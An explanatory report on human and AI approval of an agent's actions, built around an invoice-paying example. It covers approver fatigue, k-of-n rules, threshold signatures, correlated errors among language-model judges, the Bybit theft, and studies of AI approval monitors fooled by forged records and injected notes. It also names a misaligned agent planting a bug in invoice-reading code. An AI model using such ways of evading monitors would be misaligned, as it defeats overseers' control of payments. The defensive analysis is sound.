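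Because officers tire, their review sessions should be shorter. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks and sharing long reviews among several people. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the idea, but the study did not test whether a break restores attention. A company could test this by comparing officers' results on planted tests before and after breaks. It could also track how long officers spend on each request. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if complicated requests take no longer than simple ones, the officers may have stopped reading.

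None of this helps much if the approver has an incentive to say yes. In Claude Code, the user who answers the prompt is usually the person waiting for the work to finish. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the check to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, which is separation of duties. They also recommend removing targets that reward sheer output. If the invoice company rates its finance officer by the number of invoices cleared per day, every refusal lowers the officer's rating, while approving a fraudulent invoice does the officer no harm until someone discovers the fraud.

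In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. However, when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Paying approvers a bonus for catching fraud would therefore be useful alongside a shorter queue, but it would not be a good replacement for shortening the queue.

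### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Providers must also design their systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but that awareness is a weak remedy if the queue of requests is too long for anyone to act on it.

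Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a k-of-n rule with k set at two. Separate checks matter because a second person who hears the first one's conclusion may adopt it. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the uses in which a false match could do a person the most harm.

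None of this is in force yet, because a 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include biometric identification. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the 2027 date covers the part of the law that contains Article 14. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

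One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Oversight may be especially hard to standardize. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that a stop button exists, but that reveals little about whether anyone would press it in time. Planted tests would at least produce a detection rate, although Article 14 doesn't set a minimum.

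### Why keep a human in the chain

If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 13.6%, a company may have no good reason to pay a person to approve routine commands in a coding session. The case for a human approver rests on things the experiment did not measure.

One is knowledge of intent. The testers in Anthropic's study judged commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted, but many real cases depend on what the user meant. Only the user knows, for example, whether "clean up old branches" included the shared ones. A short, specific question is the best way for the agent to find out, and answering it doesn't test the user's vigilance.

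Some decisions also involve a choice between values. Suppose the company has enough cash this week to pay either the pump supplier or a small cleaning firm that may not survive a late payment. Both invoices are genuine, and checking the account numbers won't settle which to pay. A model could recommend an answer, but the owners have to live with the consequences and have a right to decide. Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument that better-aligned models won't make oversight obsolete. Agents serve people whose needs can conflict, so even a very capable agent can't satisfy everyone.

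The last argument is accountability. A finance officer can explain a decision to an auditor, lose their job over it or face prosecution for taking a bribe. These consequences give the officer a reason to refuse a bad payment, and a supplier who loses money has someone to complain to. But the officer can easily be blamed for someone else's failure. If the company sends an officer 200 requests an hour, the officer's signature on a fraudulent payment is weak evidence of who was at fault. The manager who set up the queue had more control over the outcome and should answer for it.

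## How much protection a second or third approval adds

The agent, the policy service, the finance officer and the payment program must all work together before the pump supplier's $48,000 leaves the bank. The table shows what an attacker could do after taking over one or two of them, assuming the payment program requires the policy service's approval for every payment and also the officer's signature for payments above $10,000.

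| Taken over | Unwanted payments it can cause | Legitimate payments it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Only those the approvers let through | All |
| Policy service | None on its own, but it can pass any bad proposal up to $10,000 | All |
| Finance officer | None alone, but the officer can pass any bad proposal above $10,000 that satisfies the rules | All above $10,000 |
| Payment program | Any amount to anyone | All |
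| Agent and policy service | Any number of payments up to $10,000 each, to anyone | All |
| Agent and finance officer | Any amount to any account in the vendor file | All |
| Policy service and finance officer | Any amount to anyone, once the agent proposes it | All |
| Payment program and any other component | Any amount to anyone | All |

Apart from the payment program, no single component can both propose a payment and pass it. But some of the entries are riskier than they appear. The officer in this company also approves changes to the vendor file, so the agent and the officer together could add a new account and then pay it. Having a different person approve vendor changes would prevent this. The agent and the policy service could split the $48,000 into smaller payments unless the payment program keeps its own running total. The policy service and the officer can't propose a payment,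 but anyone can email the agent a false invoice to try to get it to propose one.

The payment program also needs its own copy of the $10,000 limit. If it relies on the policy service to determine when the officer must sign, an intruder in that service can waive the signature. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a companion to the receipt draft, requires the component that executes an action to get the approval policy from its own trusted source and repeat every check. The component must confirm that all the signatures cover the same action, and that the signers are on the list, are different people and use different keys. The check for different keys catches a device that someone has enrolled under two names.

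### The power to block

Every required approver has a veto. An intruder who controls only the policy service can't steal anything without help, but can leave all suppliers unpaid. A software fault could have the same effect.

If an action needs only k of n approvers rather than all of them, no single approver can veto it. An attacker has to control k approvers to pass a bad action and n − k + 1 to block a good one. If a company requires all three of its finance officers to agree, the attacker needs three to steal and one to obstruct. If any two are enough, the attacker needs two for either. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising k by one makes theft harder and obstruction easier by one approver. Making either harder without making the other easier requires adding an approver.

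Letting approvers outvote one another makes sense when they do the same job. Two officers who have read an invoice can reasonably overrule a third who has read it too. But if the policy service rejects a payment because the account isn't in the vendor file, two officers who never looked at the account number shouldn't be able to overrule it. When only one approver checks something important, that approver needs a veto, and the company needs a quick way to repair or replace that approver.

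### Dividing the signing key

The payment program remains a single point of failure no matter how many approvers come before it, because it holds the only bank credential. If the bank accepts orders signed with a cryptographic key, the company can split that key among several machines.

A line on a graph shows how this works. Suppose the key is 7. The company draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 3x + 7, and gives each of three machines one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two machines can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn through that point for every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and they use a curve instead of a line when more than two machines must agree.

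This is still not enough, because a machine that collected two points to sign a payment would then know the whole key. A threshold signature avoids that:

1. The three machines create their shares together, so the whole key never exists in one place.
2. The payment program sends the exact payment, with its approvals, to the other machines.
3. Each machine checks the approvals itself. If they are in order, it uses its share to compute a partial signature on that payment.
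4. Any two partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature, which the bank checks with a single public key.

An intruder in the payment program then can't pay alone or stop the other two machines from paying. The third step is essential because if the other machines sign whatever the payment program sends them, the intruder can make a payment just by requesting their signatures. Schrock similarly notes that a combined key proves that enough shares were combined, but not that any human reviewed the action.

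Firms that hold digital assets for customers have long used threshold signatures. If an ordinary company's bank accepts only logins, there is no key to divide, and the company has to rely on the bank to require two separate users. Moving to quantum-resistant signatures adds another difficulty, because one standardized family is hard to divide efficiently and researchers are still working on ways to divide another.

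A system can require several approvals without special mathematics by counting ordinary signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a design for restarting halted agents in which each human signs the same record with a separate key, and software accepts the record once k different people have signed. With k set at two, the software rejected all 2,000 attempts by an attacker with one stolen key. This suggests the code works, but any program that correctly required two signatures would have done the same, and the test didn't measure how hard it is to steal a second key. The bank also has to count the signatures itself, or the program that counts them becomes the new single point of failure.

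### Approvers who fail independently

An attacker who takes over an approver controls its answer. More often, approvers simply make mistakes, and the value of adding another depends on its error rates. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this problem in organizations that choose among projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compared centralized and decentralized decision-making. In the simplest case, the centralized organization requires two evaluators to both accept a project, while the decentralized one lets either accept it alone. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the analysis to rules requiring any k of n evaluators to accept.

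Let b be the probability that an approver passes a harmful action, and g the probability that it blocks a legitimate one. Suppose all approvers have the same rates and err independently. If all n must agree, a harmful action gets through with probability bⁿ, because every approver has to miss it. A legitimate action gets through only if nobody blocks it, so the false-denial rate is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. For any k-of-n rule, the probability that an action runs is:

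```
P(runs) = sum, for j from k to n, of  C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)
```

Here p is b for a harmful action and 1 − g for a legitimate one, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j approvers from n. With b = 0.1 and g = 0.05, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful actions let through | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 9.8% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
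| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Two-of-three lets through less fraud than a single approver and blocks fewer legitimate payments. Three-of-three lets through far less fraud still, but it blocks one legitimate payment in seven. Which is better depends on what the errors cost. Suppose again that 10 of every 1,000 payments are frauds of $48,000. Compared with two-of-three, three-of-three lets through 0.27 fewer frauds per 1,000 payments, which saves about $13,000, but blocks 134 more legitimate payments. It is therefore worth using if a blocked payment costs the company less than about $97. A phone call to resolve the problem probably costs less than that, but a factory shutdown caused by a missing pump costs much more.

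Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that a bare majority is the best rule when approvers are as likely to pass a bad project as to reject a good one, and the expected loss from bad projects equals the expected gain from good ones. If the expected loss is larger and approvers are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one, the rule should require more than a bare majority. The best number of required approvals also rises as a committee grows, but by less than one for each added member.

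They also considered how much work evaluation takes. In a hierarchy, an evaluator sees only what the level below has accepted, which saves work if most projects are bad. Most payments are legitimate, so a company that needs all three approvals saves very little this way. With g = 0.05, a legitimate payment still takes 2.85 checks on average. Under a two-of-three rule, checking can stop as soon as two approvers agree, so the average is about 2.1.

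Sah and Stiglitz observed that an organization could easily make perfect decisions if evaluation had no costs. By their formula, a majority vote of 21 approvers who each miss 10% of harmful actions would let through roughly one harmful action in a million. Real committees are unlikely to do that well, because the formula assumes that members err independently.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

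Multiplying b by itself is right only if the second approver is equally likely to miss whether or not the first one did. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this condition fails even for parties who never communicate. They were studying a way to make flight software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and the computer follow the majority, but the same mathematics applies to approvers.

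Let θ be the proportion of possible approvers who would miss a particular harmful action. It's low for a crude fraud and high for a clever one. If the company picks two approvers at random, without either influencing the other, both miss that action with probability θ². Averaging over all harmful actions gives:

```
P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

The first term gives the result for independent approvers. The second term measures how much difficulty varies from case to case, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Low error rates don't show that approvers are independent, because even approvers who miss few cases may all miss the same ones.

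Suppose that 90% of frauds are crude, and an approver misses 2% of those. The other 10% are well disguised, and an approver misses 80% of those. Overall, an approver misses 9.8% of frauds, close to the 10% in the earlier table.

| Approvers | Crude frauds missed | Disguised frauds missed | All frauds missed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 80% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Two, both must approve | 0.04% | 64% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
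| Three, all must approve | 0.0008% | 51.2% | 5.1% | 0.09% |
| Three, majority decides | 0.1% | 89.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| Five, majority decides | 0.008% | 94.2% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

The second approver catches nearly all the remaining crude frauds, which were a small part of the problem, but only a fifth of the remaining disguised ones. It would take about ten approvers to get down to the 1.0% that two would reach if their errors were independent. Majority voting hardly helps, and five voters do slightly worse than three, because when most approvers would get a case wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern, including examples in which a majority vote among many versions of a program was less reliable than a single version.

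They had no data on how θ varies, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, a single program failed on two inputs in 10,000. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it took 17 when the calculation allowed for some inputs being harder for every version.

Shared errors do reduce the false denials that come from requiring every approver to agree. If two approvers reject the same odd but legitimate invoices, the second adds fewer refusals. For example, suppose a tenth of legitimate invoices look odd, and each approver blocks 41% of those and 1% of the rest. Each still blocks 5% overall, but together they block 8.3% of legitimate payments, compared with 9.8% if their errors were independent.

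The remedy is to choose approvers who find different things hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, and showed that this makes simultaneous failure less likely. In the invoice example, suppose the second approver also misses 80% of the frauds in one tenth, but a different tenth from the first approver's. Only 0.35% of frauds then get past both, fewer than if their misses were independent. A warehouse clerk who checks whether the pumps arrived might miss different frauds from an officer who checks prices, while a second officer with the same training might miss the same ones.

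### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted.

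The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests two or more programs failed together, and on two of those tests eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

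Some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. The programmers had not copied each other, yet programs from both universities failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second possibility is troubling because a company that tests its approvers on known frauds and fixes what they miss may be left with the errors that its tests and approvers share.

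The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The count includes every test that at least two of the 27 versions failed, so it doesn't measure how often a majority of three would fail. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that they were useless.

### How often language models make the same mistake

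Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Among 349 models from Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

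That measure is only indirect evidence about approvers. An approver has just one way to be wrong about a harmful action, which is to pass it, so the more useful figure is how often two models are wrong at the same time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer with a measure called CAPA:

```
CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
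```

The score measures how much two models agree beyond what would be expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Zero means independence and one means complete agreement. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every answer, and two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Among 130 models, more capable ones had higher scores, even though the researchers compared each model only with those of other developers. If the trend continues, two strong approvers will miss fewer problems than two weak ones, but a larger share of their misses will be the same.

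Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored ten percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions. An approver may likewise be most lenient toward an agent that makes the mistakes it would have made.

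Studies from 2026 with newer models measure joint errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converted the overlap into an equivalent number of independent voters:

```
effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
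```

Here ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which runs from zero for independent errors to one for identical ones. The nine models had a ρ of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so a unanimous vote is a weak guarantee. Some of this may come from the questions, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

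Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Their accuracy averaged 92%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a larger group of leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as they were among Google's models.

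In the invoice example, if two approvers have the same miss rate b and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is b² + ρb(1 − b). With b = 0.1 and the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, that probability is 6.0%. A second leading model from another company would therefore cut unsafe approvals from 10% to 6%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The example of crude and disguised frauds has a similar correlation, 0.62.

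They also found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time. If a small model missed 34% of harmful actions and was paired with a leading model, both would miss about 4.4% of them, which is better than two leading models would do. The small model might also block a third of all legitimate payments, which few companies would accept. Changing only the prompt seems to do little, since models given the same style of prompt shared no more errors than models given different ones.

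Other tests from 2026 show similar overlaps:

| Study | Task | What the models shared |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | 568 forecasting questions, three models | Error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) | Legal questions, 15 models | The same wrong answer 87% of the time when they were wrong |
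| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) | Writing code, five models | 104 names of software packages that do not exist |

In the Colombian test, the majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. The majority therefore outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of questions. A rule that lets any one approver stop an action allows a lone dissenter to block a mistake, but it also produces more false denials.

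The invented package names show how a shared error could get through two approvals. If an agent proposes to install one of the 104 invented packages, an approver built on any of the other four models may also accept the package as real. Outsiders can register some of these names and publish malicious code under them. A fixed rule that checks how long a package has existed and who published it would probably help more than adding a sixth model.

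None of these tests measured approvals of an agent's actions, and correlations vary considerably with the task. Still, the results are consistent enough that a company should test two AI approvers on the same harmful examples and count how many both approve, rather than multiply their separate error rates.

### The classifier and the tester together

Anthropic published enough data to estimate how much protection a second approval adds when one approver is a model and the other is a human, because its classifier and its 1,053 paid testers judged the same dangerous commands.

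| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a command had needed both approvals, the testers' six extra refusals would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. Adding the classifier to a human reviewer would have raised it from 13.6% to 89.6%. How much a second approval adds therefore depends heavily on which approver the company already has.

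The testers added only 0.6 points mainly because they caught few commands of any kind. Shared errors explain a little of the shortfall. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5.2% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. That difference is probably too large to be chance. But if their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six, and the total would still have been only 90.5%.

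A more attentive reviewer could add much more protection. If the human had refused half of the commands that the classifier missed, the two together would have stopped 94.5%, though this would have added an unknown number of false denials.

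## Approvers that rely on the same evidence, screen or administrator

On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. The transaction instead gave North Korean hackers control of one of the wallets, and they took about $1.5 billion, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

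Bybit required at least three people to sign a transfer from this wallet, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025). But the signers all used the same web page to see what they were signing. The page was part of Safe{Wallet}, another company's product for collecting several signatures on one transaction.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how the hackers tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer, took over the developer's workstation and stole temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. They worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice. They then changed the Safe{Wallet} page so that Bybit's signers saw the transfer they expected but signed a different transaction. The page still worked normally for other customers.

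The hackers didn't need to steal a signer's key or bribe anyone. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers found no flaw in the wallet's contracts, the programs that check the signatures and move the money. According to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), auditors had examined the underlying contract but not the approval interface.

Binding each approval to an exact transaction would not have helped on its own, because each signature already covered the exact transaction that ran. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that independent signers decode the exact data and check its effects instead of relying on what a page displays.

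More careful signers might have caught the fraud, but it would have been difficult. Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis said in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the signers had not checked the full transaction details on the hardware devices that held their keys. Rivas and colleagues also fault them for trusting the page, but note that the raw details were hard for a human to read and that Bybit had approved a similar-looking transaction before. A fourth signer using the same page and kind of device would probably have signed too.

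Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking each transaction against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. The Wilson Center suggests simulating transactions before signing and delaying large withdrawals, though a delay helps only if someone uses it to check a source other than the same page. Hong Kong's securities regulator has since told exchanges to use dedicated approval devices, show transaction details in readable form and prevent "blind signing", according to Mallesons' *SFC issues further guidance on custody of virtual assets for exchanges*.

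### Tracing what the approvers share

Approvers can share an administrator as well as a screen. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) examines thefts from bridges, services that move cryptocurrency between blockchains. The Ronin bridge required five of nine signatures, but one company, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys and could use a fifth because nobody had revoked an old delegation. Force Bridge required three of four signatures, and a single operator ran the signers whose keys the thieves stole. Mixin Network's signing material was reportedly concentrated in one cloud database.

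*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts causes of failure instead of approvers. It draws an arrow from each possible failure to every approver it could affect, then looks for the smallest number of failures that could together reach enough approvers to pass an action. If two approvers use different data services, that number appears to be two, but it is one if both services read the same database.

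To find what its approvers share, the invoice company can list what each approver reads, what software displays it, where that software runs, how the approver logs in and who can change any of this. The company then asks the same questions about each item on the list. Anything listed for both the policy service and the finance officer is a shared dependency.

| Shared dependency | Effect on the policy service | Effect on the finance officer |
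|---|---|---|
| Vendor file | Supplies the account number that the rules check | Supplies the account number the officer compares with the invoice |
| Login system | Lets people in to edit the rules | Unlocks the officer's signing key |
| Cloud account | Runs the service | Runs the approval page |
| IT administrator | Can change the rules | Can reset the officer's login and register a new key |
| Bank's account-checking feed | Confirms that the account belongs to the supplier | Puts a green tick beside the supplier's name |
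| Code the agent wrote | Extracts the amount from the invoice | Displays the amount on the approval page |

A single failure in any row could produce both approvals for the $48,000 payment to the pump supplier. The last row is easy to overlook. If the company's AI agent wrote the program that reads invoices, a mistake in that program could show both approvers the same wrong amount. A misaligned agent could introduce the mistake on purpose, and it wouldn't need to persuade the officer of anything. Someone other than the agent should review the program, and the officer should be able to open the original invoice.

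Records that look separate can share a source a step or two back. For example, a clerk may have copied the account number in the vendor file from an email, so an attacker who forges an email can corrupt both the file and the invoice. The supplier's web portal could be another record, but only if the officer finds it independently, because the attacker can choose where a link in the invoice leads.

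He and Yu prove that adding approvers without requiring more approvals can't increase the number of failures needed to pass a bad action, because any combination of failures that was enough before is still enough. Requiring more approvals doesn't help either if the same failure affects every approver. For example, one corrupted data feed can mislead three different AI models that all read it.

The company has to replace some of the shared parts. If the officer phones the supplier at the number in the signed contract, a false entry in the vendor file no longer misleads both approvers. A signing device with its own readable display would protect the officer from a corrupted approval page. The company could also have different people administer the rules and the officer's account.

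He and Yu's count is cautious in one way, since a failure that reaches an approver may not fool it. The officer, for example, might remember which bank the pump supplier uses. But if the company leaves a shared database off the list used for the count, it will think it is safer than it is. He and Yu have tested the method with calculations and simulations, so there is little evidence yet of how complete such lists are in practice.

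The table also mixes failures with different effects. An outage of the cloud account stops all payments, while an intruder who takes it over might be able to send money to anyone. A company that wants to prevent fraud and still pay its suppliers needs to know which approvers could all stop working at once and which could all approve the same fraudulent payment.

### Two lists of approvers that can be fooled together

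In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) works out what approvers' shared dependencies mean for the approval rule. Researchers have long described replicated computer systems by listing the sets of machines that may fail together. Zanolini makes two such lists for approvers.

1. The first list contains every group of approvers that one attack could fool into approving a harmful action.
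2. The second list contains every group that one attack could fool into blocking a legitimate action, or keep from answering.
3. To be safe, the rule must refuse an action when everyone who approved it belongs to a single group on the first list.
4. To be usable, the rule must allow an action when everybody approves except a group on the second list.
5. These requirements conflict if the approvers left after a blocking attack all belong to one group on the first list.

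In symbols:

```
M = the set of all approvers
A = a group on the first list (fooled into approving)
R = a group on the second list (fooled into blocking)

A safe and usable rule exists only if  A ∪ R ≠ M  for every A and every R
```

This is because the enforcement point has to decide from the answers it receives. Suppose some A and some R together include every approver. One day, a payment is fraudulent, and an attacker fools the approvers outside R into approving it, while those in R correctly refuse. On another day, the payment is legitimate, and an attacker fools those in R into refusing it, while the others correctly approve. The enforcement point receives the same answers on both days, so no voting rule or time limit can make it both refuse the first payment and send the second.

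If no such pair exists, a suitable rule is for the payment program to allow a payment unless everyone who approved it belongs to one group on the first list. Zanolini credits earlier work on replicated systems with showing that no suitable rule exists when there is such a pair, and adds that this rule is the most permissive safe one. Because the rule uses only the first list, misjudging who can be talked into blocking payments may leave suppliers unpaid, but it won't cause the company to make a fraudulent payment.

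An example with three approvers shows the difference. Suppose that for each payment an attacker can either forge one record or write a misleading note in the agent's justification, the free text that explains the payment. A forged record fools any approver that reads it. A note can cause AI models to block a payment but not to approve one, and it has no effect on a rule engine.

In the first team, an AI model reads the invoice, one rule engine checks the vendor file and another checks the supplier's portal.

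| Attack | Who approves a fraudulent payment | Who approves a legitimate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | AI model | Both rule engines |
| Forged vendor file | Vendor-file engine | AI model and portal engine |
| Forged portal record | Portal engine | AI model and vendor-file engine |
| Misleading note | Nobody | Both rule engines |

A fraudulent payment never gets more than one approval, and a legitimate payment always gets at least two, so the company can require any two approvals.

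In the second team, a second AI model replaces the rule engine that checked the portal.

| Attack | Who approves a fraudulent payment | Who approves a legitimate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | Invoice model | Portal model and vendor-file engine |
| Forged vendor file | Vendor-file engine | Both AI models |
| Forged portal record | Portal model | Invoice model and vendor-file engine |
| Misleading note | Nobody | Vendor-file engine |

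This team fails the condition. When only the vendor-file engine approves, the payment may be a fraud backed by a forged vendor file, or a legitimate payment that both models blocked because of a note. If the payment program sends it, an attacker can steal by forging one record, and if the program refuses, an attacker can stop any payment with one note, so an attacker never needs to do both.

The company could send these cases to the finance officer, who would be a fourth approver with access to other evidence. That may be the best choice, but an attacker could fill the officer's queue by adding notes to hundreds of legitimate payments.

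If one note can cause several models to block a payment, their refusals are weak evidence of fraud. The log should record that the payment didn't get the necessary approvals, and the company shouldn't blacklist the pump supplier because of the refusals alone.

### Twelve approvers and three records

Zanolini tested these ideas on invented payments, using 12 approvers, one for each pairing of four AI models with three evidence sources. The models were Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, all small models that anyone can download. The sources were the invoice email, the company's vendor record and the supplier's portal. Each approver saw its one source along with the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's justification.

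Some attacks put false details or a misleading note in one source, which only four of the 12 approvers read. Others put a note in the justification, which all 12 read. Zanolini counted an attack as fooling an approver if it made the approver give the wrong answer on at least half of the payments.

A pilot with 2,200 cases began with the older theory, which uses one list of approver groups for both kinds of failure. Two of the listed groups together included all 12 approvers, so by that theory no rule could be both safe and usable. Zanolini had committed in advance to stopping the planned larger study if this happened, and stopped it.

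The makeup of the fooled groups suggested a better explanation. The approvers fooled into passing a fraud always read the same corrupted source, whereas the groups fooled into blocking a legitimate payment had eight to ten members spread across all three sources. The groups fooled by any two blocking attacks might together include every approver, but neither attack could make the team approve a fraud.

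Because this explanation came from the data, Zanolini tested it by registering predictions and then running a confirmation study of 6,560 cases, with new payments and stronger attacks. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, all the approvers that were fooled had read the same source. The two-source rule follows directly from this result. It allows a payment if at least two approvers that read different sources agree. If only readers of one corrupted source approve a fraudulent payment, they can't satisfy the rule, however many there are.

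The study compared the two-source rule with several ways of counting votes, using attacks that had played no part in choosing the rules' settings.

| Rule | Fraudulent payments approved | Legitimate payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote (best counting rule) | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any 5 of 12 | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 | 0% | 99.3% |

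Most of the legitimate payments in the study were under attack, so a company should expect different rates on an ordinary day. The weighted vote gave more weight to approvers that had been more accurate on other attacks. Its disadvantage of 6.5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). The gap shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when the test attacks targeted a model that the attacks used for tuning had not targeted.

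Counting votes does badly because it ignores whether approvals rely on the same evidence. Suppose a forged invoice fools all four approvers that read it, so a fraudulent payment gets four approvals. On another day, a note persuades every model except Gemma to block a legitimate payment, which gets three approvals, all from Gemma. Any vote threshold low enough to allow the legitimate payment also allows the fraud. The two-source rule allows the legitimate payment because Gemma's approvals rely on three different records, and it blocks the fraud because all four approvals rely on the same invoice.

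### The attack that broke the condition

One of Zanolini's predictions failed. A single misleading note made ten of the 12 approvers block at least half of the legitimate payments it targeted. The other two, Qwen and Gemma, had both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make both approve a fraud, so this group had the same problem as the second three-approver team, on a larger scale.

When Zanolini repeatedly resampled the data, the condition held in 75% of the samples, just short of the 80% set in advance. Zanolini had also decided in advance to count this outcome as negative, and reports it that way. No rule for these 12 models is both safe and usable against every attack in the study.

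The plan also included a second team with a thirteenth approver, a rule engine that checked each payment against the vendor record. The engine ignored the note, so the remaining approvals came from two sources and the payment could go through. With the engine added, the condition held in every resample. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of legitimate payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

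One rule engine would not be enough against an attacker who could forge a record and also persuade every AI model to block the same payment. Only the engine would approve the payment, and nobody would if the forged record was the one the engine used. Zanolini calculates that if an attacker can forge b records and persuade every AI model, the system needs 2b + 1 approvers that can't be persuaded, each with its own independent record. For one forged record, that means three approvers, so that two would still approve the payment if the third was fooled.

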